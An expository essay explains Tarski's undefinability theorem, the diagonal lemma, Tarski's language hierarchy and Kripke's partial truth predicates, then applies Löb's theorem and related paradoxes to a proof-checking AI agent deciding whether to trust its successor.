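# Tarski's Undefinability Theorem, Self-Referential Reasoning in AI Agents, and Kripke's Partial Truth Predicates

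## What does it mean for a language to talk about the truth of its own sentences?

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published his undefinability theorem in 1933. Roughly, it says that if a language obeys ordinary two-valued logic and can describe its own sentences, then none of its predicates holds of exactly its true sentences. English speakers apply the word "true" to English sentences, but English also contains the sentence "this sentence is not true", which in two-valued logic would be true exactly if it were not true. In 1975 the American philosopher Saul Kripke showed that a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences, including "this sentence is not true", are neither true nor false. Both results bear on any reasoner, human or artificial, that makes general claims about the truth of its own beliefs.

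### A formal language and its interpretation

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols, and rules that determine from a string's shape alone whether it is a sentence. English has no such rules. Tarski points out in *Truth and Proof* (1969) that an exclamation may function as a sentence in one context but not in another. The usual example of a formal language is the language of arithmetic, which has numerals, variables, signs for equality, addition and multiplication, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if", and the quantifiers "for every number" and "for some number". "0 = 0" is one of its sentences. "x = 0" is not, because x stands for no particular number. It is a formula with a free variable, and it works as a predicate that holds only of zero.

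A string of symbols is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what the variables range over and what each symbol stands for. For example, "for some x, x + x = 1" is false if x ranges over the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) but true if x ranges over fractions, because one half plus one half is 1. From here on, the variables of arithmetic range over the natural numbers.

Once the interpretation is in place, the truth of a long sentence depends on the truth of shorter ones. "Not A" is true exactly when A is not. "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. "For every number x, x + 0 = x" is true exactly when "0 + 0 = 0", "1 + 0 = 1" and all the other instances are true. This last rule works because every number has a numeral. In general, some objects may have no name, so Tarski first defined satisfaction, a relation between objects and formulas (zero satisfies "x =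 0"), and then defined truth in terms of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* gives the rules in that form. For arithmetic, both definitions make the same sentences true.

Truth of this kind is classical: every sentence is true or false and none is both. Nobody has to know which.

### Turning sentences into numbers

Arithmetic is about numbers, but in his 1931 work on the limits of proof, the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to use it to talk about sentences. He assigned every sentence a number, called its code, which turns a claim about sentences into a claim about numbers.

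The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* works through a tiny case. Let the symbol "0" have the number 1 and the symbol "=" the number 5. Then "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Now take the first three prime numbers, raise them to these powers and multiply:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

So 2430 is the code of "0 = 0". Decoding works because a whole number splits into primes in only one way. The prime factors of 2430 are one 2, five 3s and one 5, which gives back 1, 5, 1. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* gives "0" the number 6 instead, so its code for the same sentence is 243,000,000. Any coding works as long as the recipe is mechanical and different expressions never share a code.

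Properties of sentences turn into properties of numbers in the same way. For example, only the symbol "0" has the number 1, so an expression begins with "0" exactly when its code contains a single factor of 2, that is, when the code is even but not a multiple of four. The language of arithmetic can express this as "for some y, x = 2 × y, and for no z, x = 4 × z". Replacing x with 2430 gives a true sentence about numbers, which anyone who knows the coding can also read as saying that "0 = 0" begins with "0". Arithmetic formulas can also express being a sentence, being the negation of another sentence, and following from two others by a rule of proof, though these formulas are much longer.

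Coding sentences as numbers gives arithmetic names for its own sentences. If A is a sentence, 'A' in quotation marks is the numeral for its code, and T('A') applies the predicate T to that numeral. The quotation marks are needed because we talk about a sentence by using its name, just as we talk about a city by using the city's name.

### The T-schema

A truth predicate is a predicate T meant to hold of exactly the true sentences of a language. How could anyone tell whether a candidate does so? Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, starts from an example that hardly anybody would dispute: the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Generalised, this becomes the T-schema, which is the collection of all sentences of the form

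T('A') if and only if A,

with one instance for each sentence A of the language. Tarski's demand is that a definition of truth count as adequate only if every one of these instances follows from it.

Although each instance of the schema looks trivial, together they determine exactly which sentences a truth predicate applies to. Suppose that two predicates both satisfy the schema. Then for any sentence A, each predicate holds of 'A' exactly when A, so the two agree on every sentence. But the schema doesn't settle any open question. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If A is the conjecture, we can be certain of the resulting equivalence without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

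The schema isn't a definition. For a language with a thousand sentences, Tarski shows how to turn the schema into one by listing cases: x is true if x is the first sentence and snow is white, or x is the second sentence and grass is green, and so on to the thousandth. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, and a definition has to be finite, so he builds truth up from the simplest formulas to the compound ones.

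The schema allows A to contain the word "true". Tarski imagines a book review with the line "Not every sentence in this book is true". The line is true if and only if not every sentence in the book is true, which is a legitimate instance of the schema, and a reader can check the line by going through the book. The difficulties all come from instances like this, where the predicate T appears inside A.

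### Object language and metalanguage

A grammar of German written in English involves two languages, the one the author describes and the one the author writes in. Tarski called them the object language and the metalanguage. The same language can play either role. If someone else writes about the English in the grammar book, that English becomes the object language, and the new author needs a metalanguage for it. When a logician says in English that "0 = 0" is true, the language of arithmetic is the object language and English is the metalanguage.

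The T-schema determines much of what a metalanguage must contain. Each instance belongs to the metalanguage and has the name of a sentence on its left and the sentence itself on its right. The metalanguage therefore needs a name for every sentence of the object language, as well as the sentence itself or a translation of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* takes German as an object language, whose sentences have English translations: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

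A language that talks about the truth of its own sentences serves as both object language and metalanguage. Its predicate T must satisfy the T-schema for every sentence of the language, including those that contain T. Coding lets arithmetic name its own sentences and describe their syntax, but this doesn't settle whether arithmetic can also express their truth.

### What a truth predicate is for

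Some of Tarski's critics concluded that the word "true" was unnecessary, because saying that "Snow is white" is true adds nothing of substance to saying that snow is white. Tarski replied with sentences from which nobody can simply delete the word. One is "The first sentence written by Plato is true", which we can't replace with Plato's sentence because no historian can tell us what it was. Another is "All consequences of true sentences are true", which is about infinitely many sentences.

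Tarski's 1969 article gives a more realistic example. A historian finds that, on one reading of an ambiguous term, all the theorems in an ancient mathematician's surviving works are true. The historian conjectures that the theorems in any lost works that turn up will also be true on that reading. Without a truth predicate, the historian cannot state this conjecture, because nobody yet knows which sentences those works contain.

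Why can't ordinary quantifiers do the job? Picollo and Schindler (2017), in *Disquotation and Infinite Conjunctions*, explain this with a contrast that goes back to the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The sentences "0 is divisible by 2", "2 is divisible by 2", "4 is divisible by 2" and so on differ only in the number they mention, so "all even numbers are divisible by 2" covers the lot. The theorems of arithmetic have no common form of this kind. To assert all of them in one finite sentence, at least in the usual formal languages, one has to talk about the sentences and say that every theorem is true. If Prov(x) is the arithmetical formula for "x is the code of a theorem", the claim reads:

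For every x, if Prov(x) then T(x).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) calls this the Global Reflection Principle of the theory. An AI agent needs a sentence of much the same form to endorse everything its own reasoning will ever produce.

The T-schema makes the principle usable. If "7 is prime" is a theorem, the principle gives T('7 is prime'), and the schema then lets us conclude that 7 is prime. Getting from individual theorems to the principle is harder. A proof uses finitely many premises, so a reasoner who can prove each theorem separately still has no proof that all of them are true. The same problem arises for very basic laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sentence "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are" implies each of its instances, but all the instances together do not imply it. A theory of truth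 therefore usually needs more than the T-schema to prove such laws.

For some purposes, a truth predicate may not need to be transparent, meaning that A and T('A') always have the same status. In a classical language, transparency amounts to the T-schema, which makes A and T('A') either both true or both false. Many philosophers hold that a truth predicate can express generalisations only if it is transparent. Picollo and Schindler find the existing arguments for this requirement unconvincing. They show that weaker principles, consistent with classical logic, can serve much of the same purpose if we regiment our talk of truth a little. They don't claim that transparency is never needed, but their argument matters for judging how much we would lose by giving it up.

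### Truth, provability and belief

Provability is relative to a theory, which is a list of axioms and rules of proof. A formal proof is a finite series of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A sentence is provable if it is the last sentence of some proof. Someone who understood none of the sentences could check a proof by comparing their shapes. Arithmetic can therefore express provability. A series of sentences has a code, just as a single sentence does, and Prov(x) means that some number codes a proof whose last sentence has the code x.

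Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that "true" does not mean "provable", even in mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has a statement in its language that can be neither proved nor disproved in the system. Let A be such a statement. In classical logic, either A or "not A" is true, so one of them is true but not provable in that system.

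A provable sentence can also be false, even in a consistent system. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If we add the false axiom that the original system is inconsistent, the enlarged system is therefore still consistent, even though it proves a falsehood. Provable sentences are guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Truth and provability do coincide in some cases, such as elementary geometry, but Tarski attributes this to languages too poor to contain the arithmetic of natural numbers.

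Belief is different again, because it is a state of a reasoner. People believe falsehoods, and every believer misses countless truths. Reasoners can easily overlook the difference between truth and their own beliefs, because anyone who asserts that snow is white must also be ready to assert that "snow is white" is true. Tarski makes this point against a critic who read the T-schema as stating when an assertion is warranted. The schema links the two assertions, but both may be mistaken. "Everything I believe is true" is a much stronger claim than any instance of the schema. Logicians often model an ideal reasoner as one that believes exactly the theorems of some theory. For such a reasoner, belief coincides with provability but is still distinct from truth.

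### The liar and the truth-teller

The liar is a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. Tarski credits the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz with a version that avoids the word "this". The version in Tarski's article, printed in red on page 65 of the June 1969 issue of *Scientific American*, states that the sentence printed in red on that page is false. It is true if and only if it is false, so its instance of the T-schema is a contradiction.

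The truth-teller is a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself true, such as "this sentence is true". We can call it either true or false without contradiction. Its instance of the T-schema amounts to "it is true if and only if it is true", which leaves no fact about anything else, such as snow or numbers, to determine whether it is true.

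## Why can no classical language contain its own truth predicate?

The liar sentence on page 65 of *Scientific American* referred to itself by its colour and its place on the page. Arithmetic has no words for colours, pages or "this", but the diagonal lemma gives it another form of self-reference. For any property that arithmetic can express, some arithmetical sentence is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Given this lemma, the proof of Tarski's theorem takes only a few lines.

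### The diagonal lemma

Take a theory that can carry out some basic arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is enough, which is a short list of axioms about adding and multiplying, without the principle of induction. According to the diagonal lemma, for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D if and only if A('D').

The proof uses a single operation, replacing the variable in a formula with a numeral. Replacing x with 7 in "x = 0" gives the sentence "7 = 0". Because expressions have codes, this is also an operation on numbers. It takes the code of a formula and a number n, and returns the code of the sentence formed by replacing the variable with the numeral for n. A computer could do this, and arithmetic can express it. Let S(x, y, z) be a formula that is true exactly when z is the output for the inputs x and y. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia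 of Philosophy then goes as follows.

1. Start with any formula A(x), and let B(x) be the formula "for some y, S(x, x, y) and A(y)". It holds of a number x if x is the code of a formula and putting x into that same formula gives a sentence with the property A.
2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable, so it has a code. Call this code k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is "for some y, S(k, k, y) and A(y)".
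4. Now work out the substitution for the inputs k and k. The formula with code k is B(x). Putting the numeral for k in place of x gives B(k), which is D. So the output is the code of D.
5. This is a routine calculation, and the theory can prove the result: for every y, S(k, k, y) if and only if y = 'D'.
6. Replace S(k, k, y) in D with y = 'D'. The theory now proves that D holds if and only if, for some y, y = 'D' and A(y).
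7. The only such y is the code of D, so D if and only if A('D').

For example, let A(x) be the earlier formula for beginning with the symbol "0". The lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to the claim that D begins with "0". D begins with "for some", so it is false. The lemma guarantees only that D is true if it has the property and false if it doesn't.

The construction is not circular. D contains the numeral for k, the code of B(x), and describes a calculation whose output is the code of D. It does not contain the numeral for its own code, and under the usual codings no sentence can. Schindler (2015), in *Type-free Truth*, compares this with a sentence on a blackboard in Munich which states that the only sentence on the blackboard in that room is false. The sentence it calls false is identified only by description, so a reader has to look at the blackboard to find out which one it is.

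### Both forms of Tarski's theorem

Suppose that some arithmetical formula T(x) holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not T(x)". This gives a liar, a sentence L for which the following is true:

L if and only if not T('L').

L is a sentence of arithmetic, so it is either true or false. If L is true, then T holds of it, since T holds of all true sentences. But then "not T('L')" is false, and so is L. If L is false, then T does not hold of it, so "not T('L')" is true, and so is L. Both cases are impossible, so no arithmetical formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, which is the semantic form of Tarski's theorem. Gödel had also found the result by 1931, when he described it in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, but he never published it.

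Once we pick an actual formula for T, L is not a paradox but an ordinary sentence of arithmetic with an ordinary truth value, and T holds of L exactly when L is false. The trivial candidate "x = x" holds of everything. Its liar is equivalent to the claim that a certain number is not equal to itself, which is false, yet the candidate holds of it. A more serious candidate is Prov(x), the formula for provability in a theory whose theorems are all true. Its liar, G, is equivalent to the claim that G is not provable. If G were provable, it would be false, and the theory would have a false theorem. So G is not provable, which makes it true, but Prov(x) does not hold of it. The lemma produces a counterexample of this kind for every candidate.

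Logicians have long found the proof of the diagonal lemma unsatisfying. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects their complaints, including Vann McGee's remark that it has a "rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality". By deriving the lemma from Tarski's theorem, Salehi shows that the theorem is not an artefact of that proof. If no formula defines truth, then for any formula A(x), the formula "not A(x)" doesn't define truth either, so some sentence D differs in truth value from "not A('D')". Since there are only two truth values, A('D') and D must have the same one. The undefinability of truth therefore implies the diagonal lemma, at least in the version that requires "D if and only if A('D')" to be true but not necessarily provable.

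Salehi also gives a proof of Tarski's theorem that doesn't use the lemma. A formula defines a number if that number is the only one that satisfies it. If arithmetic had a truth predicate, it could express "y is definable by a formula with fewer than z symbols", since this means that for some formula that short, the sentence "this formula defines y" is true. It could then also express "x is the least number not definable by a formula with fewer than z symbols". Let ℓ be the length of that last formula, and set z to 6 × ℓ. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than 6ℓ symbols (the proof counts longer variables as longer), so there is a least number with no definition that short. But the formula that defines this number has 24 + 5ℓ symbols, which is fewer than 6ℓ, and this is a contradiction. Salehi grants that it is debatable whether the proof is free of circularity, but it still shows that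 banning diagonal sentences wouldn't make truth definable.

The syntactic form of the theorem is about what a theory can prove. No consistent theory that proves the diagonal lemma also proves the whole T-schema for a predicate of its own language. The lemma gives the theory a proof of "L if and only if not T('L')". The T-schema would give it "T('L') if and only if L". Chaining these together yields

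T('L') if and only if not T('L'),

which is a contradiction in classical logic. In fact, a theory of this kind does more than fail to prove the instance of the schema for L, because it proves that instance false. The theory can be very weak. *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) gives the result for Robinson arithmetic, which is inconsistent with the set of all instances of the schema, whichever formula plays the part of T.

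Unlike the first form, this second form also rules out adding truth to the language as a new symbol T, with the T-schema as its axioms, instead of defining it from addition and multiplication. Schindler calls the result naive truth theory. The same short derivation shows that it is inconsistent, because the lemma applies to formulas that contain the new symbol as well as to those that don't.

### What the proof assumes

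The argument has four assumptions, and one way to sort later theories of truth is by which of them they give up.

- The logic is classical. We used this to treat "T('L') if and only if not T('L')" as a contradiction. Intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is true or false, is no way out, as Schindler notes. Suppose T('L'). Then not T('L'), which contradicts what we supposed, so we may conclude not T('L'). But then T('L') follows. At no point did this argument assume that T('L') must be true or false. Theories that use the strong Kleene scheme, a set of rules for sentences without a truth value, weaken the logic in a different way, and so do theories with degrees of truth.
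- T is totally defined, so it either holds or fails to hold of each sentence. In Tarski's 1933 paper this came with the languages he chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them but one were fully interpreted, meaning that every sentence was true or false. Kripke drops this assumption. So do the supervaluation theories, which count a sentence as true if it is classically true under every admissible way of filling the gaps. They keep every classical tautology even so.
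- The language contains enough arithmetic, or some other means, to express substitution. A language too poor for this escapes the proof, but it also can't describe its own sentences in any detail. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, doesn't count a proposal as a theory of the paradoxes unless it works for a language that can describe its own basic syntax.
- The T-schema holds for every sentence of the language, including those that contain T. Tarski's own hierarchy restricts the schema to sentences without T. Other classical theories, including those that revise the extension of T over and over, allow T to apply to sentences that contain it but give up some of the instances.

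### Self-reference is not forbidden

A classical language can contain sentences that refer to themselves, although people often describe Tarski's lesson as a rule against them. Kripke objects to this reading in a footnote, where he says "there are no prohibitions", only theorems about what a classical language with totally defined predicates can do. One of those theorems, the diagonal lemma, guarantees self-reference, and Kripke considers self-referential sentences as legitimate as arithmetic itself. He also gives an example that uses no coding. Let "Jack" name the string of words "Jack is short". Nobody has grounds to object, because we can name a string before we interpret it, and the result is a meaningful sentence about itself that happens to be true.

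A classical language can also define truth for many of its own sentences. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) measures a sentence by how deeply its connectives and quantifiers are nested. An equation such as "2 + 2 = 4" has depth 0. Let Tr₀(x) hold when x is the code of an equation whose two sides have the same value, which can be checked by calculation. Tr₁ covers sentences of depth at most 1. It agrees with Tr₀ on equations, and for compound sentences it follows the usual rules for truth, using Tr₀ for the parts. For example, Tr₁ holds of "not A" if Tr₀ doesn't hold of A. Tr₂ uses Tr₁ in the same way, and so on. Each of these predicates is a formula of arithmetic, and each is correct for every sentence within its depth.

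Logicians more often count only the alternations between "for every" and "for some", and ignore quantifiers with an upper limit, such as "for some x less than 100". Goldbach's conjecture is very simple on this measure, because it has one "for every" followed by a search among smaller numbers. Engström (2002), in *Satisfaction classes in nonstandard models of first-order arithmetic*, states the general result for Peano arithmetic, which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction. For each fixed degree of complexity there is a truth predicate, and Peano arithmetic proves the T-schema for every sentence of that degree. Any single proof contains finitely many sentences, so one of these predicates is enough for all of them.

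We can't combine the predicates into one that covers everything by writing "For some n, Trₙ(x)", because the n in "Trₙ" is part of our name for a formula and not a variable that arithmetic can quantify over. Written out in full, Tr₂ contains Tr₁, which contains Tr₀, and the formulas get longer without end as n increases. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) explains that a truth predicate for all arithmetical sentences would seem to need infinite logical complexity.

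The liar produces no contradiction for these restricted predicates. Let L₅ be a sentence equivalent to "not Tr₅('L₅')". If L₅ had depth 5 or less, Tr₅ would hold of it exactly when it was true, which is a contradiction. L₅ must therefore be deeper, so Tr₅ doesn't hold of it and L₅ is true. A truth-teller, by contrast, can fall within the range of a restricted predicate. Kripke points out that for sentences consisting of "for some" followed by a claim a computer could check, the truth predicate is itself a formula of the same kind, so the diagonal lemma gives a truth-teller of that kind. As a sentence of arithmetic, it is true or false, but its instance of the T-schema doesn't determine which.

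### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

To define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, we have to leave the language of arithmetic. Let level 0 be that language. Level 1 adds a new predicate T₁, which holds of exactly the true sentences of level 0. Level 2 adds T₂, which holds of exactly the true sentences of level 1, including those that contain T₁. The levels continue upwards, and each language is the metalanguage for the one below. For example, "1 = 1" belongs to level 0, T₁('1 = 1') to level 1, and T₂('T₁('1 = 1')') to level 2.

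Each level has its own liar sentence, but none produces a contradiction. The liar sentence for T₁ is equivalent to the claim that T₁ doesn't hold of it. Because it contains T₁, it belongs to level 1, and T₁ holds only of sentences from level 0. So T₁ doesn't hold of the liar sentence, which is therefore true, and T₂ holds of it.

Schindler describes a theory for T₁ whose axioms state how truth interacts with the connectives and quantifiers. This theory proves that all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. So the Global Reflection Principle for a theory becomes provable one level up in the hierarchy. But proving the stronger theory's own Global Reflection Principle requires going up another level. The same arrangement would let an AI agent vouch only for successors that reason on a lower level than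 it does.

One complaint is that English has a single word "true", with no numbers attached. A defender can reply that the word is systematically ambiguous, and that context and the speaker's intentions fix its level on each occasion. On this view, speakers begin with claims like "snow is white", call these true in a first sense, then talk about those claims in a second sense, and move to higher levels as they reflect further. Kripke suggests that a 1974 article by Charles Parsons argues along these lines. He agrees that the picture has some intuitive appeal, but he thinks it doesn't fit how people actually speak. Suppose someone remarks that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. To cover them all, the speaker needs a level higher than any that Nixon used. But Nixon may have said that Haldeman, his chief of staff, told the truth when he said that Dean lied, and the level of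 that utterance depends on what Haldeman and Dean said. The speaker doesn't know any of this, and if the level is too low, the remark won't cover everything Nixon said.

Couldn't the speaker just pick an enormous level to be safe? That would work if Nixon never did the same.

### Dean and Nixon

John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, testified against him over Watergate. In Kripke's example, Dean asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means his assertion to cover the other's.

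No assignment of levels lets Dean's and Nixon's assertions cover each other. Let d be the level of "false" as Dean uses it and n its level as Nixon uses it. A truth word applies only to sentences whose own truth words have lower levels. Dean's assertion covers Nixon's only if n is less than d, and Nixon's covers Dean's only if d is less than n. These conditions can't both hold, and if the two levels are equal, neither assertion covers the other.

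Yet listeners can often tell who is right, provided they know about the rest of what the two men said:

| Dean's other claims about Watergate | Nixon's other claims about Watergate | Dean's assertion about Nixon | Nixon's assertion about Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is true | All are false | True | False |
| At least one is true | At least one is true | False | False |
| All are false | At least one is true | False | True |
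| All are false | All are false | Open | Open |

In the top row, Dean has said something true, so Nixon is wrong that everything Dean says is false. Nixon's assertion is therefore false, like everything else he has said about Watergate, so Dean's assertion is true. In the third row, we have to judge Dean's assertion before Nixon's. The last row is the only one we can't resolve. One assertion must be true and the other false, but as with the truth-teller, no fact about Watergate or anything else determines which.

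A defender of the hierarchy can put Dean's assertion above Nixon's, and everything else they said below both. The first three rows then come out exactly as in the table, but only because Nixon's assertion no longer covers Dean's, although Nixon meant it to. In the last row, Nixon's assertion now comes out true and Dean's false. These verdicts would be reversed if we had put Nixon's assertion on top, so they reflect our choice of levels rather than anything either man did.

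Kripke finds it plausible that Dean's assertion has a level, but thinks the level should depend on what Nixon actually said, not on the wording of the sentence or a choice made in advance. His own construction works this way, and settles the first three rows without any subscripts on "true" or "false". Fixed levels guarantee that no sentence turns out paradoxical because of unlucky facts. Kripke acknowledges that his approach gives up this guarantee, and concludes that we must therefore accept truth-value gaps.

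### Levels beyond the finite ones

Numbering every use of "true" with a finite level leaves some claims out. We can say that "snow is white" is true, that the resulting sentence is true, and so on forever. Every sentence in this series has a finite level, but saying that all of them are true requires a predicate above every finite level. Logicians number levels with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and call the first level after all the finite ones ω. In 1975, Kripke observed that nobody had seriously investigated how to define the languages at these higher levels, and that doing so raised substantial technical problems. If the theory of language levels was supposed to include them, he wrote, one of its main defects was "simply the nonexistence of the theory".

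That complaint is out of date, since Schindler presents axioms, which he credits to Volker Halbach, for a hierarchy with a truth predicate at every position up to a very large ordinal. He is also unpersuaded by the objection that levels are unnatural, because a formal replacement for an everyday notion may differ from it if the replacement is useful enough. He objects instead that the hierarchy doesn't do what we want a truth predicate to do. Every sentence of the form "if A then A" is true, including those that contain truth predicates from arbitrarily high levels, but any predicate we use to state this law covers only the sentences below its own level. Adding more levels raises the limit without removing it, and we can't add levels past a certain point if we want a computer program to be able to work out the order of each stretch of the hierarchy.

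## What does the theorem stop an AI agent from doing?

In Tarski's hierarchy, one reasoner can vouch for everything another proves only if the other works on a lower level. An AI agent that plans to replace itself with an improved version would ideally be able to vouch for a successor on its own level. Tarski's theorem and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb block different steps in doing this.

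### An agent and its successor

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. Its designers let it open a gate only after it has proved that doing so is safe, using a theory S that contains Peano arithmetic and some facts about the dam. The agent is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor, which will also open gates only after proving in S that this is safe. The successor is meant to find proofs that the agent hasn't found, so the agent can't check them in advance and needs a general reason to trust them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this kind of trust under the name Vingean reflection.

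The agent's reasoning would go like this:

1. The successor opens a gate only if it has proved that opening it is safe.
2. Everything the successor proves is true.
3. So whenever the successor opens a gate, opening it is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's program. The second line is the Global Reflection Principle for S, which needs a truth predicate because the agent doesn't know which sentences the successor will prove. The third line needs the T-schema, which lets the agent infer from T('opening gate 7 is safe') that opening gate 7 is safe.

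This works if the successor uses a weaker language, say on level 0 when the agent's is on level 1. The agent can argue that the successor's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true. But the argument fails if the successor's proofs also contain the agent's truth predicate T₁. T₁ covers only level 0, and Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that covers the agent's whole language.

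So an agent on level 3 can vouch for a successor on level 2, which can vouch for one on level 1, which can vouch for one on level 0. The agent on level 0 has no truth predicate for a whole language, so it can't vouch for anyone in this way. Starting on a higher level allows a longer chain, but the chain still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Even an agent on level ω, which is above all the finite levels, has to put its successor on some finite level, perhaps the millionth, and the levels descend from there.

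### Where Löb's theorem comes in

The dam agent doesn't really need a truth predicate for its whole language. It cares only about simple sentences such as "opening gate 7 is safe", and a classical language can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed depth. For a single sentence A, the agent needs no truth predicate at all. With Prov now standing for provability in S, it can write "if the successor proves A, then A" as

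if Prov('A') then A.

Tarski's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from stating or believing this. The difficulty is proving it. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, S proves "if Prov('A') then A" only if it already proves A.

The proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves the conditional but doesn't prove A. Then adding "not A" to S gives a consistent system. This larger system proves "not A", so by the conditional it proves "not Prov('A')", which means that S doesn't prove A. It also proves that if S doesn't prove A, then S together with "not A" is consistent. So it proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem no consistent system of this kind can do.

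So the agent can prove "if the successor proves that gate 7 is safe, then gate 7 is safe" only if it could prove that gate 7 is safe without the successor's help. Here too, an agent can trust only a weaker successor, but the successor has a weaker theory in the same language rather than a weaker language. Let S₁ be S plus every sentence of the form "if Prov('A') then A". An agent that reasons in S₁ can trust a successor that reasons in S, one sentence at a time, but it can't trust a successor that reasons in S₁.

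So solving Tarski's problem wouldn't solve the agent's. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that a truth predicate like Kripke's, which applies to some sentences about truth, would do no better, because Löb's theorem still applies to S after we add any new predicates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects separately in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* that Kripke's approach leaves many of the sentences a self-reflective agent cares about neither true nor false. It proposes a probability predicate instead.

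### Changing what counts as permission

The designers might relax their rule and let the agent open a gate if it has proved either A or Prov('A'), where A is the sentence that opening the gate is safe. The agent could then act on a report that its successor has proved A. Weaver, who takes most of his examples from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, finds that this works in the simplest cases but not in every case. The agent might prove "A or Prov('A')" without being able to prove either half. The relaxed rule would not then let it open the gate, even though a proof of either half would be enough.

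The case is harder when permission depends on a general claim, "for every n, A(n)". The agent may be able to prove that every instance is provable and still be unable to prove the claim itself. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind always allows this last step. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof in S of 0 = 1". S can prove that every instance of this is provable. If n is not the code of such a proof, a mechanical check will confirm it. If n is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But if S also proved "for every n, A(n)", it would have proved its own consistency.

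Deleting "it is provable that" from whatever the agent proves doesn't work either. Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's own solution is to add a predicate for assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for it. His axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" but not "if A is assertible, then A", and the logic for sentences with the new predicate is intuitionistic. The system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rule of proof preserves assertibility. Designers could then let an agent act whenever it proves that A is assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the new system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves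 that such a sentence is assertible. This gives designers a reason to trust the agent, but it assumes that S is sound, which the agent still can't prove. The agent is therefore allowed to act without a proof that what it relies on is true.

Agents can also go wrong by trusting their future selves without grounds. *Embedded Agency* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which such agents put off a task forever because they can always do it later. If each version of the dam agent leaves an urgent repair to the next, none of them does it, even though every version was confident that a later one would.

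### Knowledge and belief as predicates

An agent that reasons about itself also needs to talk about what it knows. Let K be a predicate of sentences, so that K('A') means that the agent knows A. Two principles seem reasonable for an ideal agent. Factivity is the axiom "if K('A') then A" for every sentence A, since nobody can know a falsehood. Necessitation is a rule that lets us infer K('A') once we have proved A. The Kaplan–Montague paradox is that the two are inconsistent in any theory that proves the diagonal lemma:

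1. By the lemma, there is a sentence D such that D if and only if not K('D').
2. Suppose K('D'). Then D by factivity, and so not K('D') by line 1. This is a contradiction, so not K('D').
3. By line 1, D follows.
4. We have now proved D, so necessitation gives K('D'), which contradicts line 2.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for type-free subjective probability*, call this a mild strengthening of the liar paradox. Factivity is one half of the T-schema. The other half, "if A then K('A')", is absurd for knowledge because it would make the agent know every truth. Necessitation is much weaker than that half, but combined with factivity it still produces a contradiction. Classical theories of truth also have to give up one of the two principles. Those in the style of Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard reject factivity, while those in the style of Kripke and Solomon Feferman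 reject necessitation.

Belief doesn't require factivity, since people often believe falsehoods, but dropping factivity isn't enough to prevent inconsistency. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) attributes the inconsistency result for ideal knowledge to Richard Montague (1963) and a similar result for ideal belief to Richmond Thomason (1980). Cieśliński and colleagues prove a version for certainty, meaning probability 1. Their agent is certain of whatever their theory proves and of whatever follows from its certainties, and it is never certain of both a sentence and its negation. They also use an axiom of introspection, which says that if the agent is certain of A, then it is certain that it is certain of A.

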